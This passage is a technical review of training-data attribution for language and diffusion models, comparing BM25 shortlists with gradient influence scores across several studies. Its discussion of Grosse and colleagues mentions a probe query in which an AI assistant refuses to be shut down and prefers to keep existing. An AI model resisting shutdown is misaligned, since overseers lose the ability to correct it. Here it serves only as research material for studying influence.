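Grosse and colleagues expected relevant passages to share at least some tokens with the query. Their filter belongs to the TF-IDF family of search scores (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which give more credit for a rare word than for a common one. It is a slightly modified version of a well-known member of that family, Okapi BM25:

score(Q, D) = Σ [(k₁ + 1) × e(t, D)] / [k₁ + e(t, D)] × IDF(t)

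IDF(t) = log[(C − n(t) + 0.5) / (n(t) + 0.5) + 1]

Q is the query and D is a passage. The function e(t, D) is 1 if token t occurs in D and 0 otherwise. k₁ is 1.5, C is the number of documents in the corpus, and n(t) is the number of documents that contain t. The sum runs over the tokens of the query. The paper defines it over the tokens of D, but this must be a slip, because e(t, D) would then always be 1 and the score wouldn't depend on the query. For each query, the filter kept the 10,000 passages with the highest scores.

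Standard BM25 uses the number of times t occurs in D in place of e(t, D). With k₁ = 1.5, one occurrence multiplies the IDF by 1, two by 1.43 and ten by 2.17, and the multiplier never reaches 2.5. In the modified version, the multiplier is 2.5/2.5 = 1 when the token is present and 0 when it is absent, so k₁ has no effect. The score is therefore the total IDF of the query's tokens that the passage contains, regardless of their order or how often the passage repeats them. The IDF formula simplifies to log[(C + 1) / (n(t) + 0.5)].

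Suppose the corpus has one million documents and the query is "The keeper refused to abandon his lighthouse". Document A is "The gift shop sells lighthouse keeper dolls". Document B is "The captain would not leave his sinking ship". In the table, each word counts as one token, logarithms are natural, and the document counts are invented.

| Word in the query | Documents containing it | IDF | In A? | In B? |
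|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 990,000 | 0.01 | yes | yes |
| keeper | 2,000 | 6.21 | yes | no |
| refused | 20,000 | 3.91 | no | no |
| to | 980,000 | 0.02 | no | no |
| abandon | 5,000 | 5.30 | no | no |
| his | 300,000 | 1.20 | no | yes |
| lighthouse | 500 | 7.60 | yes | no |

A scores 0.01 + 6.21 + 7.60 = 13.82, and B scores 0.01 + 1.20 = 1.21. B is about the same thing as the query, someone who won't leave their post, but it cannot make the 10,000-document shortlist because 20,000 documents contain "refused" and each of them scores at least 3.91.

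### What the filter hides

Grosse and colleagues got some useful results from the filtered data but had two objections to the filtering. One is that it makes comparisons between queries hard to interpret. If two queries have different influential passages, the model may have drawn on different data, or the filter may have supplied different candidates. For example, the shortlists for the same question in English and in Korean would have almost nothing in common, so the top passages would differ even if the model relied on the same training data for both.

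Comparing two models on the same query is safer, because the filter depends only on the text and selects the same candidates for both models. The filter could still make the models look more alike than they are if it removed passages that influenced one of them.

Their other objection is that the filter hides abstract generalisation, where a model learns from a passage that expresses a related idea in different words. Some such passages still pass the filter. In one query, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down and says it would prefer to go on existing. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage in the filtered data was a dialogue between the body parts of a chronically ill person, which has nothing to do with AI. The query has more than 80 words, most of them ordinary, so a passage on another subject can score fairly well on everyday vocabulary alone.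 This is much less likely with a short query.

The filter is well suited to finding memorised text, because a copied passage shares many tokens with its source even after some rewording. Grosse and colleagues examined many of the assistant's outputs and found no clear case of copying, apart from famous quotations and queries designed to test for it. To check that influence scores could detect copying, they ran six famous passages, including part of the Gettysburg Address, through an unfiltered scan. For all six, the top results contained the exact passage.

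### One pass over the data for many queries

Their alternative was query batching, which computes each training gradient once and uses it for many queries. But a query's vector H⁻¹ g(query) has an entry for every weight under study, so only a handful fit in memory at full size. Keeping them on disk doesn't help, because loading a gradient takes longer than computing it.

Grosse and colleagues therefore compressed the query vectors. The gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of one term per token. Each term is a column of numbers multiplied by a row, like (p − y)hᵀ in the output layer. The gradient's rank is the smallest number of such terms that add up to it, so it is at most the number of tokens in the query. Multiplying by H⁻¹ removes that limit, but they found that 32 terms still gave almost the same influence scores. For a matrix with 8,192 rows and 32,768 columns, rank 32 means storing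 1.3 million numbers instead of 268 million. Hundreds of queries then fit in memory and can share one scan of the data.

They scanned at least 10 million passages, or about 5 billion tokens, which takes as many gradients as 1,000 shortlists of 10,000 passages. If 200 queries share the scan, it takes 50,000 gradients per query, five times as many as with the filter. The filter needs fewer gradients unless about 1,000 or more queries share a scan of that size. The main reason to batch queries is therefore to remove the bias towards shared words. For a handful of queries, the filter needs far fewer gradients.

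The scan covered only a fraction of the corpus, and Grosse and colleagues think it probably missed some passages more influential than the ones they found. To decide how far to scan, they fitted a power law to the highest scores from an initial scan of about 5 million passages. They used the power law to estimate how many random passages they would have to score to find ten as influential as the filter's top ten. For most queries, the estimate was about 5 million. Finding the filter's top ten required scoring only 10,000 passages, so filtering was about 500 times as efficient as random sampling.

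The paper doesn't report the filter's recall, but the same estimate gives a rough idea of it. Ten in 5 million is two per million, so if the corpus held 500 million passages, about 1,000 of them would be at least as influential as the tenth-best on the shortlist. The shortlist contains ten of those 1,000, a recall of 1%, which is 500 times better than chance. In a larger corpus the recall would be lower.

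Such low recall may not matter if the aim is to find a few strong examples, because no single passage dominated. In the eight plotted queries, no passage had an influence above 1, which would multiply the probability of the completion by about 2.7. For the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of scanned passages accounted for 12% to 52% of all positive influence, depending on the query. In a scan of 10 million passages, that 1% is 100,000, so a shortlist of 10,000 can hold only a sample of the influential data, which the filter selects by word overlap.

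### What the unfiltered scans found

In the unfiltered scans, the smallest model's top passages tended to share short runs of words with the query, while the largest model's top passages were more often related to it in theme.

| Query | Influential for the 810-million-parameter model | Influential for the 52-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant refuses to be shut down | Texts on Anglican bishops and Israeli coalition politics, with words such as "continue" and "existing" | A novel in which a ship's computer pleads with the crew to stay; a man close to death in the desert |
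| Word problem about selling clips | A legal document about the clips on a lift cable | A calculation of the average number of friends in a group |
| Assistant jokes that Justin Bieber is Canada's prime minister | Texts that mention "Nickelback" or "ball-in-a-cup", as the query does | Political satire, fake news and parodies |
| Assistant rejects a deal between its "helpfulness" and "harmlessness" modules | An online comment with the phrase "a race to the bottom" | An article on how to design an AI system's objectives |
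| Binary search code with meaningless variable names | Text that repeats the letters A, B and C | A binary search written in Java |

A word filter would probably keep much of the middle column and drop much of the right-hand one. Grosse and colleagues don't report these passages' TF-IDF ranks, so this is a guess from the wording. They also selected the examples, setting aside passages whose influence came from only a few tokens and sometimes showing the second, third or fourth result because it was more interesting. The contrast was smaller for simple factual queries, where the top 100 passages often contained the necessary fact regardless of model size.

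The filter can also miss influence that comes entirely from shared words. For a query about making paperclips, the smallest model's most influential passage was the word "paper" repeated hundreds of times. The filter counts a repeated token once, so this passage would get a very low score.

Influence across languages is an even harder case for a word filter. Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential English passages for each of two queries, the shutdown query and one about what water is made of. They then translated both queries into Korean and Turkish and rescored the same passages. In the smallest model the passages had almost no influence on the translated queries, but their influence grew with model size. A Korean query and an English passage share hardly any tokens, so the filter would drop nearly all of these passages. The researchers didn't search for the passages most influential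 on the Korean query, so their results don't show how high the English ones would rank.

Averaged over 50 queries, influence in the largest model was spread almost evenly between the lower, middle and upper layers, but scoring different layers turned up different kinds of passage. One query completes "Inflation is often measured using" with "the Consumer Price Index". When the researchers scored only the lower or only the upper third of the layers, the top passage contained that phrase. When they scored only the middle third, the top passage discussed several economic indicators without mentioning the index. A word filter is therefore more likely to select passages that act through the lower and upper layers.

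The filter can also make the opposite error because of word order, keeping passages that have little influence. Grosse and colleagues made up a fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and wrote training passages that stated it in different ways. Passages that gave the office before the name had high influence on a query in the same order. When the name came first, the influence was much lower, and deleting the office made no further difference. The filter gives both orders the same score. The influence step would rank the reversed passages low, but they could still take up places on the shortlist when more than 10,000 passages match the query.

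Sindlinger and colleagues cite this work as evidence that surface features rather than meaning drive influence scores. That is a fair description of the 810-million-parameter model but a poor one of the 52-billion-parameter model.

### Later work that preselects by shared words

Some later studies also avoid the filter. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) keeps many query gradients in memory and samples the pretraining data. Sindlinger and colleagues score a random sample of 5 million sentences.

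In *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026) provide the recall figure that Grosse and colleagues' paper lacks. They ranked 100,000 documents for each of 100 queries, by BM25 and by EK-FAC influence on six language models of up to about 1.7 billion parameters. For the open model OLMo2-1B, which has about one billion parameters, the two top-100 lists shared 11% of their documents. On average, 34% of BM25's top 100 were in the influence ranking's top 1,000, and 28% of the influence ranking's top 100 were in BM25's top 1,000.

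Anders and colleagues emphasise this asymmetry and suggest retrieving candidates with BM25, then reranking them by influence. The 34% is encouraging because it means that the documents BM25 ranks highest are often influential. But a BM25 shortlist of 1,000, or 1% of the documents, has a recall (R@100) of 28%. This is 28 times better than chance, but it still misses 72 of the 100 most influential documents. FastIF's neighbour search had a recall of about 20% with a similar share of its training set, although the models and the influence rankings were different.

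Individual queries also varied widely around the average, from almost complete agreement between the two rankings to none at all. Recall could well be lower for larger models, if their influential passages share fewer words with the query. It would also fall if the shortlist stayed at 1,000 while the corpus grew. However, the shortlist saves a lot of computing time. Scoring all 100,000 documents for one query took about an hour on 16 GPUs. At the same rate, 1,000 documents would take 36 seconds, plus any fixed overhead.

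The curvature term made influence agree more with word overlap. When Anders and colleagues ranked documents by gradient dot products alone, the agreement in the top 100 fell from 11% to 1%. Grosse and colleagues saw the same thing in their 810-million-parameter model, where the top passages clearly shared tokens with the query under EK-FAC but had no noticeable connection to it under the plain dot product. This may be because H⁻¹ shrinks the directions in which gradients are usually large, much as IDF discounts common words.

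Word overlap also works better for some kinds of query than for others. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* tests each method by training the model for one step on the passages the method ranks highest and measuring the change in the probability of the query. On Wikipedia text, BM25's top-ranked passage changed the probability by 159%, more than any other method's. On literary text, where style mattered more, BM25's top 20 changed it by 104%, compared with 43% for random passages and 471% for the best method. A filter built on BM25 would probably miss more of the influential data for questions of style than for questions of fact.

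In *Effective In-Context Example Selection through Data Compression* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the filter saves time and also supplies all the relevance to the query. The method chooses three or four worked examples to put in a language model's prompt. It retrieves 100 candidates with BM25, adds an influence score to each candidate's BM25 score, and keeps the best. The influence score measures how far an example would move the model's parameters. It doesn't depend on the query, so without BM25 the method would rank the examples in the same order for every query. On five datasets and four GPT-2 models, the method did about 6% better on average than BM25 alone. Sun and colleagues didn't test the influence score without the filter, so the loss from keeping only 100 candidates is unknown.

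Preselection can also make a benchmark easier. *Select or Project?* (Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) tested whether gradients could match a paraphrased training example to its original. The dataset had 988 examples, but each paraphrase was compared with only the five closest by BM25, which always included the original. This cut the number of gradient comparisons by more than 99%. Comparing full gradients identified the original 99.3% of the time. In a harder version, the model under study wrote a new answer to the paraphrased prompt, and accuracy fell to 21.8%, compared with 20% for guessing.

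Because the original is always a candidate, the benchmark has no proxy error, and its scores measure only the ranking step. They are also upper limits on the accuracy of a search through all 988 examples, where the original would have more competitors to beat. The four competitors are difficult in terms of wording, but an example with different wording and a very similar gradient would never be among the five candidates. The benchmark therefore can't measure how often such an example would outrank the original.

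## Fact tracing: passages that state a fact and passages that teach it

Fact tracing is the search for the training text behind a model's factual answer, such as completing "Carleton College is located in the following country" with "USA". Word overlap should work best as a filter when the query is a fact like this, because training passages that mention both names are the obvious candidates and the rarer name makes them easy to find. In most benchmarks, text retrieval is better than influence scores at finding passages that state the fact. But the passages that the better influence methods select usually affect the model's answer more, and many of them don't state the fact.

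### A benchmark with selected candidates

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) set out the task and built the first benchmark for it in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*. They took Wikipedia sentences from T-REx, an existing dataset that labels sentences with the facts they express, and hid one of the names in each fact. They then fine-tuned mT5-base, a language model with 580 million parameters, to fill in the missing names. A query is a simple sentence with a gap, such as "Kenneth Leighton plays ___", and the correct results are the training sentences labelled with the same fact. The main comparison used only queries that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards.

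They compared BM25 with two methods that use the model. One is Garima and colleagues' sum over saved stages of training, with the cosine between gradients in place of the dot product. The other takes the cosine between the model's internal representations. Scoring a few hundred examples by gradient took about 15 minutes per query, so scoring all 1.56 million was out of the question. Compressed gradients would have been faster, but a poor result might then have been the fault of the compression. Akyürek and colleagues instead scored a small candidate set for each query, made up of four groups:

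- every training example that states the fact
- BM25's top 100 results
- 100 random examples with the same answer as the query
- 100 other random examples

They included the third group because the model-based methods tended to return examples with the right answer, whatever the subject.

The main measure was the mean reciprocal rank (MRR). A query scores 1 if the top result states the fact, 1/2 if the first correct result is in second place, 1/3 if it is in third, and so on. The MRR is the average over all queries. BM25 reached 0.78 without tuning. The best gradient version reached 0.62, the best representation version 0.64, and the two added together 0.68.

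The gradient method is at a disadvantage on real facts for two reasons. The query and the training sentence often share wording, which helps BM25. mT5 had also been pretrained on Wikipedia, so it may have learned little from fine-tuning, and the gradient for a fact the model has already learned is close to zero. Akyürek and colleagues call this second problem saturation. To avoid both problems, they made another dataset about 5,000 invented entities, gave each entity several names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", and paraphrased the relations between them. On this dataset the gradient method had an MRR of 1.00 and BM25 had 0.88. Nearly all of the gradient method's top ten results were correct, compared with about half of BM25's.

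### How the candidate set affects the scores

As in Hinterleitner and colleagues' paraphrase test, a small candidate set inflates most methods' scores by leaving out nearly all the wrong answers. Suppose a method ranks the correct sentence above 99% of the wrong ones. With 300 wrong candidates, three rank above the correct one, so the reciprocal rank is 1/4. With 19.6 million, about 196,000 rank above it, and the reciprocal rank is practically zero.

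Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, found a similar drop with TRAK, a method that compares compressed gradients after a curvature correction. Its MRR fell from 0.401 with 300 wrong candidates per query to 0.001 over all 19.6 million sentences. They attributed the drop mainly to two details of how TRAK computes and scales its scores, which had done little visible harm in the small test.

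In Akyürek and colleagues' benchmark, BM25's score is essentially what a full search would give, because the candidate set includes the 100 passages that compete most strongly with the correct ones in BM25's ranking. The other methods' scores are upper limits, since a full search could only lower them. The gradient method's loss to BM25 on real facts therefore stands, but its win on the invented facts is less certain.

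A candidate set can also hurt a method's results by leaving out correct sentences. Akyürek and colleagues prevented this by using the labels to add them all, but a real search has no labels. Their set also leaves out most of the examples that might influence the answer without stating the fact, and the benchmark counts any it does include as errors.

### TrackStar and a full pretraining corpus

Chang and colleagues did without a candidate set. They trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of English web text with 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens. For each of 5,415 facts, they then scored every passage with their own method, TrackStar. It represents a query or passage z by the vector

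G(z) = R^(−1/2) P [g(z) / √V]

and the score is the cosine between the vectors of the query and the passage. V holds the typical squared size of each parameter's gradient, which the training software had already estimated, so dividing by √V stops a few parameters from dominating. P is a random projection that compresses the result to 65,536 numbers. R stands in for the Hessian. Chang and colleagues estimate it partly from the queries' own gradients, so that it shrinks whatever all the queries have in common, such as the wording of the prompt. The stored vectors for C4 take up 87 terabytes.

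The TrackStar paper compares its method with BM25 and with Gecko, a general text-embedding model that uses nothing from the model under study. Another language model judged whether each passage stated the fact. In a sample checked by hand, this judge was wrong about 13% of the passages it had accepted and 11% of those it had rejected.

To measure a passage's effect on the model, they used a test they call tail-patching:

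1. Start from the fully trained model and record the probability it gives to the correct answer.
2. Train it for one more step on a single retrieved passage, with the same settings as in pretraining.
3. Record the probability again. The change is the passage's score.
4. Do the same for each of the method's top ten passages, starting from the original model each time, and average the changes over passages and queries.

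| Method | MRR | Facts with a passage that states them in the top ten | Average change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11% |
| TrackStar without R | 0.252 | 39.3% | +1.95% |
| TrackStar without R or scaling to unit length | 0.003 | 1.5% | +0.04% |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer about two and a half times as much as BM25's did. Most of TrackStar's advantage came from scaling the vectors to unit length. Without this scaling, the search often returned long, irrelevant passages with large gradients, much like the outliers that ranked highest in BERT classifiers.

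The passages in BM25's top ten that don't state the fact probably explain at most part of its low score for effect. In an earlier experiment on the T-REx sentences, Chang and colleagues also tail-patched the sentences that T-REx labels as stating the fact. These raised the probability by 0.52%, only slightly more than BM25's choices (0.41%) and much less than TrackStar's (0.90%). The order was the same for facts the model knew and facts it got wrong.

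Tail-patching measures the effect of one more training step on a passage after training has finished. This favours gradient methods, because a gradient dot product estimates almost exactly that effect. A passage that taught the model a fact early in training may have little left to add, so it can score low even though the model learned the fact from it.

### What the influential passages contain

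Chang and colleagues sorted TrackStar's top ten passages by how they related to the fact. For facts whose two names occur together in 100 to 1,000 passages of C4, close to 40% of the results stated the fact, and about another 40% contained at least part of one name. Across all facts, 62% of the results contained at least part of the answer's name. Such passages may simply make the model more likely to give that answer to any question.

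The top results for individual queries show several other ways in which a passage can support an answer:

| Query and answer | A top TrackStar result | Likely connection |
|---|---|---|
| Alemayehu Shumye died in: Addis Ababa | A biography of a different man called Alemayehu | The name suggests Ethiopia |
| Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema's native language: Dutch | A family history saying he was born in Amsterdam | The birthplace implies the language |
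| Disneyland is named after: Walt Disney | "Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw" | The same relation between different names |
| Cadillac was formed in: Detroit | An advertisement for a comics podcast | None that is apparent |

The last row looks like a plain error, and Chang and colleagues found a few others like it. They also found that larger models and longer training brought TrackStar's results closer to passages that state the fact. A text retriever's results may therefore match influence more closely in a more capable model, although the two still differed greatly in the 8-billion-parameter model.

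### Removing the passages and retraining

Retraining avoids some of the problems with tail-patching. *TRAK* (2023), which introduced the method of that name, used retraining to test a small version of mT5 on Akyürek and colleagues' real facts. It removed either the passages with the highest TRAK scores, the passages most similar to the query under BM25, or the passages labelled as stating the fact. Only removing the passages with the highest TRAK scores caused a large change in the model's answers, even though TRAK had done worse than BM25 at finding the labelled passages. The paper therefore distinguishes "fact tracing" from "behavior tracing".

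A model may learn a fact without the passages that state it. Akyürek and colleagues give the example of a model that reads that Barack Obama was born in Honolulu and learns that he was born in Hawaii. A model may also have learned the fact in pretraining, and the experimenters remove only fine-tuning data.

Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2 models from scratch on Wikipedia, so the models could not have learned the facts earlier. For every fact the first model learned, they removed all sentences that named both halves of the fact, and sentences that named only one half if that name was not too common. They then trained a new model on the remaining text. It lost 261 of roughly 660 facts but gained some others, so accuracy on facts with enough support in the corpus fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. Of the ten most influential sentences for each lost fact, on average 19% named both halves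 and 66% named only one.

Those one-name sentences did not necessarily teach the fact. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that scaling gradients to unit length gives too much weight to a single name in a very short sentence.

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the removal test with newer models and a smaller version of the same set of real facts. This version has 6,708 training examples, including ten supporting examples for each of 285 queries. The gradient method in the table, LESS, rescales gradients roughly as the training software does and then compares their directions.

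| Model | Supporting examples in BM25's top 50 | Supporting examples in LESS's top 50 | Facts still correct without BM25's top ten | Facts still correct without LESS's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 78.0% | 17.4% | 49.3% | 36.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 85.8% | 16.5% | 35.7% | 30.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.6% | 3.6% | 39.3% | 29.3% |

LESS found very few of the supporting examples for the largest model, yet removing the examples it chose did more damage than removing those BM25 chose. The test had no control with random removals, and it used only queries that the original model had answered correctly in all five runs. Some of the drop under both methods may therefore be due to retraining alone. Still, removing LESS's choices did more damage in all three models.

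*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* reports a similar test on whole sentences that a model generated from literary prompts. Removing the passages chosen by the paper's own gradient-based method had more effect than removing those chosen by BM25, Gecko or TrackStar.

### Why gradient scores miss passages that state the fact

Part of the disagreement may come from flaws in the influence scores. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, point to the prediction error, which also makes the gradients of well-fitted examples small in a classifier. With the usual training loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token, it appears as the factor 1 − p:

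gradient of −log p = (1 − p) × gradient of −log[p / (1 − p)]

The words that state a well-learned fact therefore contribute almost nothing to the passage's gradient. Averaging over all the tokens in the passage then dilutes that small contribution with the gradients of irrelevant words.

Yu and colleagues replaced the loss with −log[p / (1 − p)], which removes the factor of 1 − p from the gradient, and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. They tested this on Qwen3.5-4B, a language model they had fine-tuned on invented facts, with 50 documents per fact and an equal number of decoys in the same format as the queries. The plain gradient dot product found 1% of the supporting documents, and the version with both changes found all of them.

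Retraining showed that the change also helped on Akyürek and colleagues' real facts. Removing TRAK's top passages lowered accuracy by 8% with the original scores and by 40% with the new loss. For EK-FAC, the drop rose from 30% to 46% with the new loss and the ten-token rule. So the older gradient rankings had missed many passages that mattered. If better scores rank passages that state the fact higher, a text shortlist should also include more of their top-ranked passages. Results on Yu and colleagues' invented facts suggest this, since BM25 also did well there because of the facts' distinctive names.

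### Results on other tasks

DATE-LM also covers tasks other than fact tracing. In data selection, each method picks training examples that resemble a target task, and the score is the accuracy of a model trained on them. In safety filtering, each method ranks about 10,000 training examples, and the score (area under the precision-recall curve, at most 1) is high if the few unsafe ones come first. The table shows results for a one-billion-parameter model in the first row and Llama 3.1 8B in the rest. "Best gradient method" means the better of LESS and the plain gradient cosine in each row.

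| Task | Random | BM25 | Representation similarity | Best gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing pretraining data (average of seven tests) | 49.8% | 50.3% | 50.2% | 50.3% |
| Choosing fine-tuning data: general knowledge | 60.2% | 59.5% | 61.2% | 60.0% |
| Choosing fine-tuning data: school mathematics | 59.6% | 60.2% | 59.2% | 59.5% |
| Choosing fine-tuning data: reasoning puzzles | 65.6% | 62.5% | 65.9% | 65.5% |
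| Finding unsafe examples | – | – | 0.989 | 0.627 |
| The same, with refusals of unsafe requests added | – | – | 0.585 | 0.442 |
| Finding support for real facts (top 50) | – | 86.6% | 37.0% | 25.7% |
| Finding altered facts (top 50) | – | 31.3% | 62.5% | 62.6% |

For data selection, the methods performed similarly to each other, and often similarly to random choice. Gradients therefore gave little benefit, though they took about 11 times as much computation as BM25.

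Jiao and colleagues designed the task in the last row to remove BM25's advantage. They chose 20 answers and replaced each with a wrong one in half of its training examples, changing "Italy" to "Canada", for instance. The fine-tuned model then made the same substitutions when answering new questions, and each method had to find the altered examples. These examples share the query's substitution but not its subject, so matching words is much less useful.

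Representation similarity and the gradient cosine found equal shares of the altered examples in the 8-billion-parameter model, but removing their top-ranked examples had very different effects. After retraining without the ten examples that representation similarity ranked highest for each answer, the model still gave the altered answer 20.2% of the time. Without the gradient cosine's top ten, it did so 1.0% of the time. Not all gradient methods worked this well, as the rate was 23.0% with LESS and 32.5% with the plain dot product.

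The safety task has a similar split. Representation similarity was nearly perfect at finding unsafe examples for the largest model, and LESS was much worse. Jiao and colleagues then removed each method's top 30 examples and retrained the models. The models trained without LESS's examples gave fewer fully unsafe answers in all nine combinations of model and test set. The results are noisy, though. On one test set, removing representation similarity's examples raised the largest model's rate of unsafe answers from 60% to 74%.

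### Text retrieval as a first stage

BM25 or a text embedding makes a good shortlist for finding evidence for a fact, and the influence step may be unnecessary. On C4, reranking BM25's results with TrackStar could even move passages that state the fact lower in the ranking. But a shortlist that contains these passages may still leave out the examples with the largest effect on the model.

None of these studies measured how many of those examples a text shortlist keeps. Akyürek and colleagues had no full gradient ranking to compare with. Chang and colleagues ranked the same 365 million passages with BM25, Gecko and TrackStar. They could have counted how many of TrackStar's top passages were in BM25's top 10,000, but they reported only each method's own scores. Jiao and colleagues and Yu and colleagues also ranked whole training sets both ways but did not report the overlap. The closest figure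 is still the 28% recall that Anders and colleagues reported for a BM25 shortlist of 1% of the documents.

The difference in tail-patch scores shows that BM25's top ten and TrackStar's top ten are different, but a shortlist of 10,000 passages chosen by shared words could still contain both. Whether a passage makes the shortlist probably depends on how rare the words it shares with the query are. The biography of the other Alemayehu would have a good chance, because few passages contain that name. The sentence about Gerlaw City would probably be left out, because it shares only "is named after" with the Disneyland query, and a great many other passages contain that phrase.

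## An image-embedding shortlist checked by retraining

FastIF's retraining test used only ten queries and did not include the similarity search alone as a control. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, using a model that generates images from captions. Their shortlist contained the training images that looked most like the query. The shortlist did as well as full scoring when they removed the 500 or 1,000 top-ranked images and retrained, but when they removed 4,000, it did worse on one of three measures and possibly on a second.

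The experiment used a diffusion model, which makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. In training, the program adds noise to a photograph, and the model learns to predict that noise from the noisy photograph and its caption. The loss is the squared error of the prediction, averaged over noise samples and noise levels. The training set was MSCOCO, which has 118,287 photographs with about five captions each. A query is a generated image with its caption.

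### Scoring by unlearning

The scoring method is a variant of Attribution by Unlearning (AbU), which the same group introduced in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*. AbU makes the model forget the generated image, then checks which training images the model has become worse at. The first step changes the parameters θ to

θ′ = θ + (α/N) F⁻¹ g(query)

where α sets the size of the step and N is the number of training images. F is the Fisher information matrix, which stands in for the Hessian. The step raises the loss on the query, and F⁻¹ limits the damage to the rest of what the model has learned. The score of a training image is then the rise in its own loss:

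score = loss(example, θ′) − loss(example, θ)

For a very small step, this is approximately (α/N) g(example)ᵀ F⁻¹ g(query), which is the influence formula with F in place of H and a positive sign for helpful images. AbU takes a larger step and measures the loss directly, so it needs only forward passes for the training images, not gradients. It also needs only one round of unlearning per query, whereas unlearning each training image in turn would take 118,287 rounds.

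The method needs the curvature term F⁻¹. When the group took plain gradient steps without it, removing the highest-scoring images had no more effect than removing images at random. The original AbU kept only F's diagonal. Wang and colleagues replaced this with EK-FAC, the approximation that Grosse and colleagues used for language models, and called the result AbU+. Both versions change only the weights that connect the caption to the image.

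Measuring the training images' losses takes most of the time. AbU+ evaluates each image at 20 noise levels with each of its five captions, which makes 100 forward passes per image and nearly 12 million per query. This takes about two hours on one GPU.

Wang and colleagues wanted scores for 5,000 queries to train an encoder that predicts influence. To save time, they scored only each query's 10,000 nearest neighbours according to DINO, a general-purpose image encoder trained on unlabelled images, without any information from the model under study.

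The shortlist cut the time to 15 minutes per query, or 1,250 GPU-hours in total instead of about 10,000. Scoring about a twelfth of the images therefore reduced the time eightfold. If scoring time is proportional to the number of images, each query also takes roughly five minutes of fixed time, presumably for the unlearning step.

### What the retraining test measured

For each of 110 generated images, Wang and colleagues removed the top 500, 1,000 or 4,000 training images by AbU+ score, trained a new model from scratch, and compared it with the original. They did this once with scores for the whole training set and once with scores for the shortlist only. They don't restate the shortlist's size for this test, but it was presumably the same 10,000.

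Training one model took about 16 hours, so testing one method on every query at all three sizes takes over 5,000 GPU-hours. *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) calls this kind of test the only reliable one for diffusion models, but reduces the computation by removing the images selected for 20 queries at once. This can remove up to 40% of the training data, so each query's result also depends on the images removed for the other 19.

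Wang and colleagues' first measure is the rise in the loss on the query. The other two compare the images that the original and retrained models generate from the same starting noise and caption. Diffusion models trained separately on the same data usually produce similar images under these conditions, so if the retrained model produces a very different image, the removed photographs probably mattered. The second measure is the mean squared error between the two images, and the third is their similarity according to CLIP, an encoder for both images and text. The more the images differ, the higher the error and the lower the similarity.

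The table also includes results for removing DINO's nearest neighbours without scoring them, the control that FastIF lacked. The figures after ± are standard errors.

| Measure | Images removed | Random | Nearest by DINO | AbU+ on the shortlist | AbU+ on all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in query loss (thousandths) | 500 | 3.5 | 4.8 ± 0.2 | 5.8 ± 0.2 | 5.8 ± 0.2 |
| | 1,000 | 3.5 | 5.6 ± 0.2 | 7.1 ± 0.2 | 7.1 ± 0.2 |
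| | 4,000 | 3.5 | 8.1 ± 0.4 | 9.7 ± 0.4 | 11.0 ± 0.3 |
| Squared error between images (hundredths) | 500 | 4.1 | 4.5 ± 0.2 | 5.4 ± 0.2 | 5.6 ± 0.2 |
| | 1,000 | 4.1 | 5.3 ± 0.2 | 6.3 ± 0.3 | 6.2 ± 0.2 |
| | 4,000 | 4.0 | 5.9 ± 0.2 | 6.9 ± 0.3 | 7.5 ± 0.2 |
| CLIP similarity (tenths) | 500 | 7.9 | 7.4 ± 0.1 | 7.1 ± 0.1 | 7.2 ± 0.1 |
| | 1,000 | 7.9 | 7.1 ± 0.1 | 6.7 ± 0.1 | 6.8 ± 0.1 |
| | 4,000 | 7.9 | 6.3 ± 0.1 | 5.8 ± 0.1 | 5.8 ± 0.1 |

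Removing random images raises the loss by 3.5, whether 500 or 4,000 are removed, probably because the original model generated the query and any other model fits it slightly worse. The effect of a selection is therefore the increase above 3.5, which is 1.3 for DINO's 500 nearest neighbours and 2.3 for the 500 images that AbU+ picks from the shortlist. The scoring step clearly improves on the similarity search at all three sizes.

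### Whether the shortlist lost anything

Wang and colleagues conclude that the shortlist does not significantly reduce performance. This fits the results for 500 and 1,000 images, where the two versions of AbU+ are within about one standard error of each other on every measure.

It is harder to defend at 4,000, where the rise in loss falls from 11.0 to 9.7. The 11.0 may be a rounding error, since the paper's main results give 10.70 ± 0.32 for what appears to be the same test, but using 10.70 still leaves a gap of 1.0. If the two averages were independent, the standard error of their difference would be about 0.5, so the gap would be at least two standard errors. Both versions used the same 110 queries, so a query-by-query comparison would probably be more precise, but Wang and colleagues don't report one.

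The other two measures are less clear. The squared error falls by 0.6, about 1.5 standard errors, and CLIP similarity doesn't change. The shortlist probably lost something at 4,000, but not much. If we take 10.7 as the figure for full scoring, the shortlist kept 6.2 of the 7.2 points above random, or 86%.

### How the number wanted affects the shortlist

Selecting 500 images from a shortlist of 10,000 keeps 5% of them, while selecting 4,000 keeps 40% and leaves the influence scores much less room to correct the similarity search. A user who wanted 10,000 images would get the whole shortlist regardless of their scores.

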